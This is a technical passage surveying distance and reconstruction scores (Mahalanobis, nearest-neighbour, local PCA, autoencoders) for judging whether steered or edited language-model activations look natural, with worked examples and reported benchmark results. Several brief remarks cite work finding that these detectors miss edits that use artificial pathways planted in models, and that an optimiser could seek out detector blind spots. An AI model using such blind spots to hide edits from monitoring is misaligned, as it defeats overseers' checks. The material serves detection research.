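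The cut-off should come from activations that were not used to fit the covariance, whatever the repair. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) had only 200 clean examples, so it could not easily set any aside. It reduces the change at each layer to one number, giving 28 to 48 numbers per example, and applies a shrunken Mahalanobis distance to those. To set the cut-off, it leaves out each example in turn, refits the covariance to the other 199 and scores the one left out. Without shrinkage, fitting to 200 Gaussian examples in 48 dimensions would give new examples an average $d^2$ of 64 instead of 48, so the correction matters even at this modest size.

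### Keeping only the leading components

Another way to avoid inverting tiny variances is to keep only the first $k$ principal components in the sum. This also reduces dilution, but it can discard the components that show a state is unnatural. In the running example, the first component accounts for 95 per cent of the variance, which would normally seem enough. But B has a coordinate of 0 along it, so keeping only that component gives B a distance of 0, the best possible score.

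A residual term covers the discarded directions:

$$r^2 = \sum_{i>k}\big(u_i^\top(x-\mu)\big)^2.$$

For B, $r^2$ is 2, while the natural average is 0.1. Scoring $r^2$ separately from the truncated distance keeps a large departure in the leading components visible. Dividing $r^2$ by the average discarded variance puts the two on the same scale, but with thousands of discarded directions, adding them brings back the dilution that truncation was meant to avoid. If each score has a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent, the combined rate is at most 5 per cent.

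Experiments on image classifiers give conflicting results about which components matter. Ren and colleagues tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, could recognise photographs from another set, CIFAR-10, as unfamiliar. The AUROC of the truncated distance peaked at 0.80 with 76 components and fell as they added more. In contrast, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a distance using only components 10 to 512 performed as well as the full distance, even though the first nine components explained about 70 per cent of the variance.

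Later work suggests that a universal rule is unlikely. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) added and removed components in several image models. Some models needed only a few leading components, others needed most of them, and one performed best mainly with low-variance components. Explained variance measures how much natural activations vary along a direction, not whether edits leave the natural region along it.

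### Class-conditional and relative distances

A single mean and covariance describe one ellipsoid, so they fit separate clusters badly: in the two-cluster example, the midpoint $(0, 0)$ has $d^2 = 0$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class its own mean $\mu_k$ while using one covariance for the variation within classes, $\Sigma_w$:

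$$d_k^2 = (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_w^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

Their score is the smallest $d_k^2$ over all classes. The midpoint scores 18, well above the cut-off of 5.99. When an edit has a known target class, we also need the distance to that class. For example, an activation left at the centre of the low cluster scores 0 even if the edit was meant to move it to the high cluster, for which $d_k^2$ is 72.

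Lee and colleagues' 2018 method detected unfamiliar images well largely because of two additions to the basic distance. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with a cut-off that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. The distance at the final layer detected 54.5 per cent of the house numbers. Slightly altering each input to make it look more familiar before scoring raised this to 92.3 per cent, because familiar and unfamiliar images respond differently to the alteration. Combining scores from several layers instead gave 91.5 per cent, and using both additions gave 96.4 per cent.

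The first addition does not carry over directly to edited activations, since no input produces them. A researcher can still use the second by making the edit, running the remaining layers and scoring their activations too. *TrustMix* (2026) likewise found that averaging the distance over intermediate layers gave a better signal for unusual inputs than using the last layer alone.

To reduce dilution, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance $d_0^2$ under a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together:

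$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}^2 = \min_k d_k^2 - d_0^2.$$

Directions along which the classes do not differ contribute nearly the same amount to both terms, so their contributions nearly cancel. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1 in the 1,024-dimensional simulation and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR-100 task. The advantage was often small or absent when the researchers fine-tuned publicly available networks that had already been trained on much larger datasets. One such network had an AUROC of 0.94 with the ordinary distance and 0.93 with the relative distance.

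Cancellation is a serious drawback for scoring edits. Moving a state by $(1, -1)$ from the centre of the high cluster, $(0.95, 0.95)$, to $(1.95, -0.05)$ raises one concept and lowers the other, which breaks the relation between them as B does. The variance in that direction is 0.1 both within each cluster and overall, so the move adds 20 to both $d_k^2$ and $d_0^2$, and the relative distance stays at −0.95. The method is designed to ignore variation that all classes share, so it also ignores an edit that violates a regularity they all share. Detecting such an edit requires the ordinary class-conditional distance.

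### Dividing out length

The dilution calculation was optimistic because real activations are not Gaussian. Suppose natural activations have mean zero and would be Gaussian except that their overall length also varies by 10 per cent. Since $d^2$ depends on squared length, it now varies by about 20 per cent, so its standard deviation is roughly 820 in 4,096 dimensions. The edit that added 100 to the score moves it by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

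In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found this kind of variation in image models on which Mahalanobis distance performed badly. In one such model, lengths varied far more than expected under a fitted Gaussian, both within and between classes. Short activations received low distance scores whether the images were familiar or not, so the detector missed many unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein divide every activation by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and do the same to each new activation.

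Across 44 models trained on or adapted to the ImageNet collection of photographs, this reduced the average false-positive rate from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. The rate is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts with a cut-off that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. All but three models improved. Two of those three used a training recipe that already produced lengths close to the Gaussian prediction, which supports Müller and Hein's explanation.

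Janiak and colleagues replaced full normalisation with an adjustable version, $x/\lVert x\rVert^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ scales it to length 1. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Over 12 models, the average false-positive rate was 37.2 per cent without normalisation, 36.0 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and 35.3 per cent when they chose $\beta$ from the geometry of familiar images. *MahaVar* (2026) also found little benefit on one set of ImageNet tests, where full normalisation raised the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.879 but also raised the false-positive rate from 48.4 to 48.9 per cent.

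All these tests measure whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar images, whose activations the network computed normally. An edit can produce an activation that no image produces, and the main thing wrong with that activation may be its length. Full normalisation hides an abnormal length, as it does for C, so this variant needs a separate length score even if it does well on photographs. Success on unusual inputs also doesn't reliably carry over to edits. Liu and Chen found Mahalanobis distance inconsistent at identifying edits that reached the right answer through artificial pathways planted in language models.

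### Using the distance to limit steering

Vogels and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance to choose the strength of an edit before making it. Their method, In-Distribution Steering, sets a separate strength at each layer and token position:

1. Collect last-token activations from prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour and from prompts on which it does not. Subtract the second mean from the first to get the steering vector $v$.
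2. Fit principal components to both groups together, and keep enough to explain 40 per cent of the variance.
3. In this reduced space, find the mean and covariance of the group with the wanted behaviour. Set the cut-off $\varepsilon$ at the 95th percentile of its distances.
4. For each activation $h$, choose the largest strength $\alpha$ for which $h + \alpha v$ stays within distance $\varepsilon$.

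The last step has an exact solution. Let $y$ be the difference between $h$ and the target mean after projection and whitening, and let $w$ be the steering vector after the same transformation. The constraint is

$$\lVert y + \alpha w\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2,$$

which expands to

$$a\alpha^2 + b\alpha + c \le 0,\qquad a=\lVert w\rVert^2,\quad b = 2\,w^\top y,\quad c=\lVert y\rVert^2-\varepsilon^2.$$

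As $\alpha$ grows, the activation moves along a straight line. If the line crosses the permitted ellipsoid, the two roots of the quadratic mark where it enters and leaves. The method chooses the exit point:

$$\alpha = \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}.$$

In the two-cluster example, let the high cluster be the target, with $\varepsilon^2 = 5.99$ and $v = (1.9, 1.9)$. For an activation at the centre of the low cluster, $a = 72$, $b = -144$ and $c = 66$, so $\alpha$ is about 1.29 and the steered activation lands at $(1.5, 1.5)$. A strength of 1 would put it at the centre of the target, but the method maximises strength and so moves it to the far edge of the allowed region. Whenever the constraint can be met, the steered activation therefore lies at a distance that only 5 per cent of the target activations exceed. An activation already at the centre of the target is also moved to the edge, with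 $\alpha = 0.29$.

When $b^2 - 4ac$ is negative, the quadratic has no real root, so the line misses the ellipsoid and no strength satisfies the constraint. The method then uses $\alpha = -b/2a$, which moves the activation to the point on the line closest to the target mean. Suppose the starting point is $(0.05, -1.95)$, the centre of the low cluster moved by $(1, -1)$. The fallback strength is 1, and the activation ends at $(1.95, -0.05)$, where $d^2$ is 20, more than three times the cut-off. In-Distribution Steering can therefore make a substantial edit that leaves the activation off-distribution by the method's own measure.

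*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when an activation is unfamiliar, whereas the fallback of Vogels and colleagues is still meant to produce the behaviour. It scores the prompt's activation before steering, using a different measure, and reduces the steering strength once the score passes a chosen percentile of a reference set. If the score exceeds every reference score, it doesn't steer at all. This reduces control on unusual prompts.

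### Tests on six language models

Vogels and colleagues compared their method with two others. One adds the steering vector at a constant strength of 1 or 1.5. The other, MERA, sets the strength with a linear formula and leaves the activation unchanged if it is already far enough along the steering direction. The main measure is steering performance impact (SPI). If steering increases the share of answers with the desired behaviour, SPI is the increase divided by the share that lacked the behaviour before. If steering reduces the share, SPI is negative, and its size is the decrease divided by the share that had the behaviour before. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, and very high values usually indicate incoherence.

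The table gives averages over three open-ended tasks: inventing plausible details, favouring short-term rewards, and complying with or refusing requests. Each cell shows SPI followed by perplexity.

| Model | In-Distribution Steering | Constant strength 1 | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.49 / 5.96 | 0.41 / 5.54 | 0.15 / 9.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.60 / 3.63 | 0.26 / 2.96 | 0.49 / 3.80 |
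| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.55 / 4.88 | 0.35 / 4.73 | 0.05 / 7.41 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 / 5.73 | 0.29 / 5.15 | 0.16 / 8.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.56 / 3.69 | 0.26 / 3.20 | 0.31 / 4.53 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.64 / 4.60 | 0.33 / 4.13 | −0.06 / 11.93 |

In-Distribution Steering had the highest SPI on every model, but its perplexity was somewhat higher than that of constant steering. Even with its strength raised to 1.5, constant steering averaged an SPI of 0.27 over the six models, against 0.55 for In-Distribution Steering. On the refusal task, however, constant steering at a strength of 1 did slightly better than In-Distribution Steering on two of the three smallest models and clearly better on the third.

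The method also ranked first on five of the six models in tests that required a single-token answer, but it did badly on some general-knowledge questions. On the MMLU benchmark with Qwen-2.5 7B, its SPI was −0.49, so steering spoiled about half of the previously correct answers. The target region came from prompts that the model answered correctly, so either many activations failed to reach it, or reaching it was not enough to produce a correct answer. The results don't include how often the method used its fallback, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

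Part of In-Distribution Steering's advantage over constant steering may come from steering more strongly. In Gemma-2 2B, its strength, averaged over layers and token positions, ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 across the three tasks, compared with 0.08 for constant steering. In-Distribution Steering also selects layers by how well the steering vector separates the two groups of prompts, so the distance constraint isn't the only difference between the methods.

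The comparison with MERA has a similar weakness, because the researchers calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-classification dataset and then used it for every task. On refusal in Gemma-2 2B, MERA had an average strength of 0.28 and a perplexity of 18.1, while In-Distribution Steering had an average strength of 0.12 and a perplexity of 7.9. Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapse to excessive steering. But on the short-term-reward task, In-Distribution Steering had a higher average strength, 0.33, and a perplexity of 4.0. Average strength alone therefore doesn't predict collapse, although tasks may differ in how much steering they tolerate.

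The researchers also varied the settings on Gemma-2 2B across five datasets. SPI was highest and most stable when the principal components retained 30 to 42 per cent of the variance. This fits their reason for reducing the dimension as well as the dilution argument. But changing the number of components also changes $\varepsilon$ and $w$, and therefore the permitted strength, so the improvement may not come from better measurement.

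A looser cut-off also slightly improved steering, as expected if stronger edits change more answers. This is not evidence that edits begin to fail at the 95th percentile. The results for these tests include SPI but not perplexity, so they don't show whether the looser cut-off also reduced coherence.

Two controls would isolate the contribution of Mahalanobis distance. One would steer the same layers at the same average strength without adapting the strength to each activation. The other would keep the adaptive rule but replace Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance. Vogels and colleagues derive the formula for this Euclidean version but report no results for it.

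## Nearest-neighbour and local-subspace distances

Mahalanobis distance reduces the natural activations to means and a covariance, so it can't detect the empty middle of a loop, and it can't detect a gap between clusters unless someone labels them beforehand. Nearest-neighbour distance keeps the reference activations and measures how far an edited activation lies from the closest ones. In the two-cluster example, the midpoint $(0, 0)$ had a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the overall mean. But with 1,000 reference activations, the midpoint is typically about 0.4 from its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.025 for a natural activation.

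### Distance to the k-th nearest activation

For an activation $h$, sort the $n$ reference activations by their Euclidean distance from $h$, and call the $k$th of them $x_{(k)}$. The $k$-nearest-neighbour distance is

$$r_k(h) = \lVert h - x_{(k)}\rVert.$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the distance to the nearest natural activation. A larger $k$ makes the score depend less on any single reference activation. The score is also a rough guide to density. A ball of radius $r_k$ around $h$ holds $k$ of the $n$ reference activations, so a small radius means the region is dense.

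*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) introduced this score for recognising images unlike a network's training data. The method divides every activation by its length before searching for neighbours. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so this version ranks neighbours by direction alone. On one ImageNet network, normalising lowered the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, by 61 percentage points, to 38.5 per cent. Familiar images produced longer activations, so without normalisation these lay far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

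That reason doesn't necessarily apply to edits. Adding a steering vector usually changes both the length and the direction of a hidden state, which is why *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the two. A normalised search measures only the change in direction, so it is worth computing $r_k$ with and without normalisation.

The cut-off can be a high percentile of the reference activations' own $r_k$ values, as in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). Each search has to skip the activation it starts from, which would otherwise count as its own first neighbour. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* does this when it sets the scale for its steering control. It measures $r_k$ from the last activation of the prompt to examples of the undesired behaviour, then uses that value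 for every token of the reply. The control can therefore detect an unfamiliar prompt, but it doesn't check where steering puts the activations.

Grant and colleagues note that several edited activations can share the same nearest neighbour. Averaging nearest-neighbour distances over many edits therefore doesn't reveal when a method makes activations too alike. A method that replaced every activation with a copy of one natural activation would have an average distance of zero.

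### Comparisons with Mahalanobis distance

In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour distance $r_k$ gave fewer false positives than Mahalanobis distance. With the same CIFAR-10 network, the average false-positive rates were 29.2 per cent for $r_k$ and 37.9 per cent for Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, the rates were 54.7 and 87.4 per cent.

In later and larger comparisons, Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours. Across their 44 ImageNet models, Müller and Hein found an average false-positive rate of 48.9 per cent for nearest neighbours, against 42.5 per cent for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 34.9 per cent for Mahalanobis distance with length normalisation. The normalised version beat nearest neighbours on every model. One of the 44 was a ResNet-50 trained, like some of the networks in the 2022 tests, by contrastive learning, which pulls images of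 the same class together. On that network, nearest neighbours scored 47.0 per cent and ordinary Mahalanobis distance 95.5, but normalising lowered the Mahalanobis rate to 44.5. On this network at least, the advantage of nearest neighbours over ordinary Mahalanobis distance came from dividing out length, not from keeping individual activations.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder with 655 images that ImageNet's labellers had wrongly assigned to one of its classes. Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than normalised Mahalanobis distance on all eight networks and worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance on seven.

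There is less evidence from language models. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small language model, on five kinds of text unlike its training data. The mean AUROC was 0.65 for nearest neighbours, 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.78 for the model's perplexity. On posts from the forum 4chan, the AUROC for both distances was below 0.5, so these posts tended to get smaller distances than text from the training distribution.

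The choice of reference set can matter far more than the choice between nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), a study of detecting unusual events in surveillance video, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.71 and Mahalanobis distance 0.70 when the reference frames came from the same dataset as the test frames. Both fell to about 0.50 when the reference frames came from another dataset.

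All these tests use activations that a network computed from real inputs, so the results may not carry over to edited ones. The supporting theory may not carry over either. Sun and colleagues prove that a cut-off on $r_k$ reproduces the best possible classifier, up to errors in estimating density, if unfamiliar activations are equally likely anywhere the natural density is low. Edited activations are not spread out like this, because a steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction and an optimised edit moves activations in whatever direction improves its objective.

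### Choosing k, and the problem of sparse regions

Sun and colleagues used validation to choose $k$, selecting 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1 per cent of the ImageNet activations, the best value fell to 10, so $k$ should shrink with the reference set. But these values don't transfer well. *MahaVar* also subsampled ImageNet, tried values up to 50 and selected 3 on every network. Someone scoring edits usually has no labelled bad edits to validate on, so it is safer to report results for several values of $k$.

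Repeated activations make small values of $k$ redundant. In the pronoun prompts described earlier, 9,600 prompts can produce as few as 40 different activations at the noun, each repeated 240 times. Every $k$ from 1 to 240 then gives the same distance. Removing duplicates before computing distances avoids this.

A large $k$ penalises rare but natural activations. Suppose one real input in 1,000 produces an activation near B, the point $(1, -1)$ of the running example. A reference set of 50,000 then has about 50 activations there. At $k = 10$, the nearest neighbours of an activation near B all come from this group, but at $k = 200$ some must come from the main cloud, which gives the activation a high score even though it is natural.

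Activations in sparse regions look unusual even when $k$ is small. If the reference activations fill a $D$-dimensional region and the density falls by a factor of 1,000, $r_k$ grows by a factor of $1000^{1/D}$, which is about 32 in two dimensions and 2 in ten. The local outlier factor, an older method, corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Sun and colleagues, however, it had a false-positive rate of 40.1 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for plain $r_k$ on the same network. The correction makes natural activations in sparse regions look less unusual, but it can also do this for unnatural activations nearby.

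### Distance concentration and the cost of searching

In many dimensions, the distances from a point to all the others become nearly equal. This is called distance concentration. Suppose natural activations vary independently by one unit in each of 4,096 coordinates. Two of them are about 90.5 units apart on average, and even the nearest of a million is still about 86 away. Now move an activation 10 units in a direction perpendicular to its neighbours. Its nearest-neighbour distance rises from 86 to

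$$\sqrt{86^2 + 10^2} \approx 86.6,$$

which is only about one standard deviation of the distances that natural activations have anyway. Mahalanobis distance diluted a shift of this size about as badly.

Real activations depart from this model because their lengths can vary more than a Gaussian's, as in the image networks of Müller and Hein, and because correlations reduce the effective number of dimensions. In the extreme case where one direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, distances hardly concentrate, but they mostly measure position along that direction. A quick check is to compare a natural activation's nearest-neighbour distance with its average distance to the reference set. If the two are almost equal, the ranking of neighbours carries little information.

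Searching also takes a lot of computation, because each score requires comparison with stored samples. *ReMaD* (2026) cites this as a reason to avoid the method. One million activations with 4,096 coordinates take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. An exact search needs roughly 4 billion multiplications per scored activation, while Mahalanobis distance needs about 17 million. Fast libraries make this manageable. For Sun and colleagues, searching the whole ImageNet training set raised the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds. Searching 1 per cent of the set added no measurable delay, and the false-positive rate rose only from 38.5 to 39.2 per cent. But a random 1 per cent would keep only about one of every 100 activations in a rare region, so it is better to thin out the crowded regions and keep the rare cases.

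### Local PCA distance

Nearest-neighbour distance treats all directions alike. The next two measures instead ask whether an activation lies on the surface that its neighbours suggest. Both appear in the appendix of Grant and colleagues. The local PCA distance of an edited activation $v$ takes four steps:

1. For each reference activation $x_i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the neighbours' principal components and keep enough of the leading ones, $U_i$, to explain at least 95 per cent of their variance. These span an estimate of the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at $x_i$.
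3. Remove from $v - x_i$ everything that lies along this tangent space, and measure the length of what remains.
4. Take the smallest result over the reference activations:

$$D_{\mathrm{PCA}}(v) = \min_i \big\lVert (I - U_iU_i^\top)(v - x_i)\big\rVert.$$

Grant and colleagues describe the measure as the residual at the nearest reference activation, but their formula takes the smallest residual across all reference activations. The two versions differ greatly on a curved manifold. Suppose natural activations lie densely along a circle. Every point outside the circle lies on one of its tangents, so the formula gives a value close to zero however far away the point is. Using only the nearest reference activation gives the point's distance from the circle. Anyone reporting this measure should therefore say which version they used. Liu and Chen avoid the problem by fitting a single subspace to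 the 30 natural activations closest to the edited one.

### Local linear reconstruction error

The local linear reconstruction error starts from the $k$ reference activations nearest to $v$. It finds the weights $w_j$ that best rebuild $v$ from them, and scores what is left over:

$$D_{\mathrm{LLR}}(v) = \min_w \Big\lVert v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j x_j\Big\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j = 1.$$

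The weights are the solution $w$ of $(G + \lambda I)w = \mathbf{1}$, rescaled to sum to one. Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $G$ is the matrix with entries $G_{jl} = (v - x_j)^\top(v - x_l)$. The small ridge term $\lambda$ keeps the problem solvable when $G$ has no inverse.

Grant and colleagues' constraint allows negative weights, so the result is not necessarily the convex combination they describe, which would lie between the neighbours. *Locally Linear Embedding and its Variants* (2020), a tutorial on the method that inspired this score, warns that large positive and negative weights can cancel and still sum to one. The reconstruction can then lie far outside the neighbours.

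### A worked example

Five reference activations lie on the diagonal, at $(-2,-2)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The table gives scores for edits B and C from the running example, computed without a ridge term. The normalised search omits $(0,0)$ because it has no direction.

| Score | B = (1, −1) | C = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, normalised | 1.41 | 0 |
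| Local PCA distance | 1.41 | 0 |
| Local linear reconstruction error | 1.41 | 0 |

Every neighbourhood here lies along the diagonal, so the tangent space is the diagonal. B is 1.41 from that line. C is on the line, so both local measures give it a distance of zero. The reconstruction reaches C by extrapolating: $4 \times (2,2) - 3 \times (1,1) = (5,5)$. A residual measures only distance from the subspace, not movement along it, so it can't detect oversteering in a direction that natural activations use. Requiring non-negative weights would stop the reconstruction at $(2,2)$ and give C an error of 4.24.

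The ridge term also limits extrapolation, but how much depends on the arbitrary choice of $\lambda$. Take $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ as the neighbours and set $\lambda = 1$, which is 2 per cent of the trace of $G$. The weights then shrink to 2.25 and −1.25, and C's error rises from 0 to 2.47.

Nearest-neighbour distance detects C but may miss B. Each reference activation is 1.41 from its nearest neighbour, exactly as far as B is from the line, so a cut-off based on those distances would not flag B. The local measures do flag it, since natural activations in this example have a residual of zero. Reporting a neighbour distance and a local residual separately covers both cases.

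The local measures also need a suitable $k$. If $k$ is too small, the neighbours miss some of the directions in which the manifold extends. If it is too large, they include points where the manifold has curved away from the tangent. On a circle of radius 1, a neighbour 0.2 away lies 0.02 off the tangent, but one 0.6 away lies 0.18 off it. *LLE with low-dimensional neighborhood representation* (2008) points out that once there are more neighbours than dimensions, they can reconstruct every point perfectly, so thirty neighbours would make the reconstruction error useless in a 20-dimensional projection.

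With full-size activations, by contrast, thirty neighbours vary in at most 29 of 4,096 dimensions. If a departure has no preferred direction, those 29 dimensions contain only 0.7 per cent of its squared length, so removing that part barely changes the distance. This may be why the two scores had average AUROCs within 0.02 of each other in every comparison of successful edits in the language models that Liu and Chen tested.

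### Small moves in directions natural activations never use

In the toy network described earlier, a misleading edit can land close to natural activations. The natural class-A activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, which are 1.41 apart. Grant and colleagues add a mean-difference vector to a class-B activation and get $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which is only 0.87 from each class-A activation, closer than they are to each other. But no natural activation in either class has a negative fourth coordinate, and the edited activation switches on a unit that is inactive for all the natural ones. Its residual from the line through the two class-A activations is 0.5, compared with 0 for those two activations.

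In a large model, the score can be even more misleading if the reference set contains the activation that the edit started from, because the nearest-neighbour distance then can't exceed the length of the edit. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a 10-unit edit would score at most 10, while unedited activations from new inputs would score about 86. Smaller edits would look more natural, whatever their direction. Both scores often rated edits that worked through artificial pathways as more natural than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest a related reason for this, which is that small edits were enough to trigger the pathways, while genuine successes often needed larger ones. Removing the starting activation and its near-duplicates from the reference set stops the edit's length from capping the score, but it doesn't make the score sensitive to direction.

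## Reconstruction error from principal components and autoencoders

The local measures compare an activation with a few neighbours. A reconstruction score instead fits one compressor to the whole reference set. An encoder $f$ turns each activation into a shorter or sparser code, a decoder $g$ rebuilds the activation from that code, and the score is the size of the error:

$$e(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x))\rVert.$$

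Compression relies on regularities in the training data, so it should fail on activations that lack them. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates this with a network that was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and can't rebuild a picture of a shoe.

### Principal components

The simplest compressor keeps the first $k$ principal components and discards the rest. Its error is the residual introduced earlier as a supplement to Mahalanobis distance. In the running example, it depends heavily on $k$:

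| Components kept | A = (1, 1) | B = (1, −1) | C = (5, 5) | Natural activations (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No choice of $k$ lets PCA reconstruction error detect both edits. With one component, it detects B but misses C, as the local PCA distance does. With none, the score is the distance from the mean, which detects C but not B. With two, PCA reconstructs every point perfectly, so the error is always zero and neither edit is detected.

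Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the general proof behind C's escape. Let the columns of $V$ be the components kept, and measure activations from the mean, so that the reconstruction of $x$ is $VV^\top x$. Any point in the retained subspace has the form $x = Vc$. Since $V^\top V = I$,

$$VV^\top x = VV^\top Vc = Vc = x,$$

and the error is zero however long $c$ is. Starting at the edge of the natural activations and moving outwards within the subspace therefore gives points arbitrarily far from all of them with no error at all. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum learns the same subspace, so it has the same blind spot.

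### Autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder uses neural networks for $f$ and $g$ and trains them to minimise the average of $e(x)^2$ over natural activations. It can follow a curve, such as the loop of weekdays, where PCA would need a flat surface containing the whole loop. But the objective includes only natural activations, so training does not discourage the autoencoder from reconstructing other activations well too.

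Bouman and Heskes show that small autoencoders trained on two-dimensional data can accurately reconstruct points far from that data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, the same units tend to stay active, so the network becomes linear there and can reconstruct distant points as PCA does. Autoencoders trained on two separate clusters also accurately reconstructed some points in the gap between them. A half-strength edit that leaves a hidden state between two clusters could therefore go undetected because its reconstruction error is low.

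Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in an autoencoder trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. Decoding a code from outside the natural range gave an image that resembled none of the three digits. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. The failures depended on the digits and the random seed, and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes searched for them deliberately, so the experiment doesn't tell us how often an ordinary edit would land in such a region. But an editor that minimised reconstruction error as part of its objective would also be searching for these regions.

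The size of the code, or bottleneck, is hard to choose. If it is too small, the autoencoder reconstructs even natural activations poorly, and if it is too large, the network can learn to copy its input. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) reports that no setting worked on all the image datasets tested. For one type of autoencoder, a deeper network with a larger memory raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.92 for telling digits from familiar pictures of clothing. The same change lowered it from 0.99 to 0.89 for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from familiar house numbers.

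Reconstruction error can even be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. When Graham and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.03, meaning that the house numbers nearly always had lower error than the CIFAR-10 images, apparently because their textures were simpler. Activations close to the mean may have misleadingly low error too. With PCA, moving an activation halfway to the mean halves its error, so an edit that removes most of the content can make the activation look more natural.

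### Denoising and variational autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder $r$ learns to recover a natural activation from a noisy copy, by minimising the average of

$$\lVert x - r(x+\varepsilon)\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. If the natural activations are Gaussian, the best denoiser multiplies the departure from the mean along component $i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\sigma^2)$. Applying it to an activation without added noise leaves an error of $\sigma^2/(\lambda_i+\sigma^2)$ times that departure. In the running example with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the error is 0.29 for A, 1.18 for B and 1.47 for C, against a natural root mean square of 0.39. Both bad edits now stand out. This is the ideal Gaussian solution, though. Noise of this size almost never carries a training input as far as C, so a flexible network's output there is extrapolation.

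More noise leaves less information about the original, so the noise level acts as an adjustable bottleneck. Graham and colleagues used a diffusion model, a denoiser trained at many noise levels, to rebuild each image from 100 different noise levels. They standardised each error against the errors for familiar images and averaged the results. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose to 0.98, but it was 0.40 with squared error alone. Most of the improvement came from also comparing images with a perceptual measure, which uses the internal features of another vision network. Activations have no standard equivalent of that measure, so the result is weak support for using denoising error on them.

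A variational autoencoder encodes each activation as a Gaussian distribution over codes. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how much this distribution differs from a standard normal distribution. The penalty can reveal an extreme code even when the decoder reconstructs the activation well. In the running example, the best linear version with one code coordinate gives penalties of 1.5 for A, 1.0 for B and 13.5 for C, compared with an average of 1.5 for natural activations. Reporting the two terms separately helps because C stands out in the penalty and B in the reconstruction error.

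Looking at the code doesn't always help. Graham and colleagues also added the code's Mahalanobis distance to an ordinary autoencoder's error. This raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.95 for clothing against digits, but only from 0.03 to 0.04 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

### Sparse autoencoders

The bottleneck in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the small number of features that are active at once. In the version that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, describe, the code is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, the reconstruction is $Dz$, and training minimises

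$$\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features.

SAEs make sizeable errors even on natural activations. Luo and colleagues measured Fréchet distance and added loss, and found that the reconstructions fall outside the natural distribution and worsen the language model's predictions. A high error on an edited activation is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the activation is unnatural.

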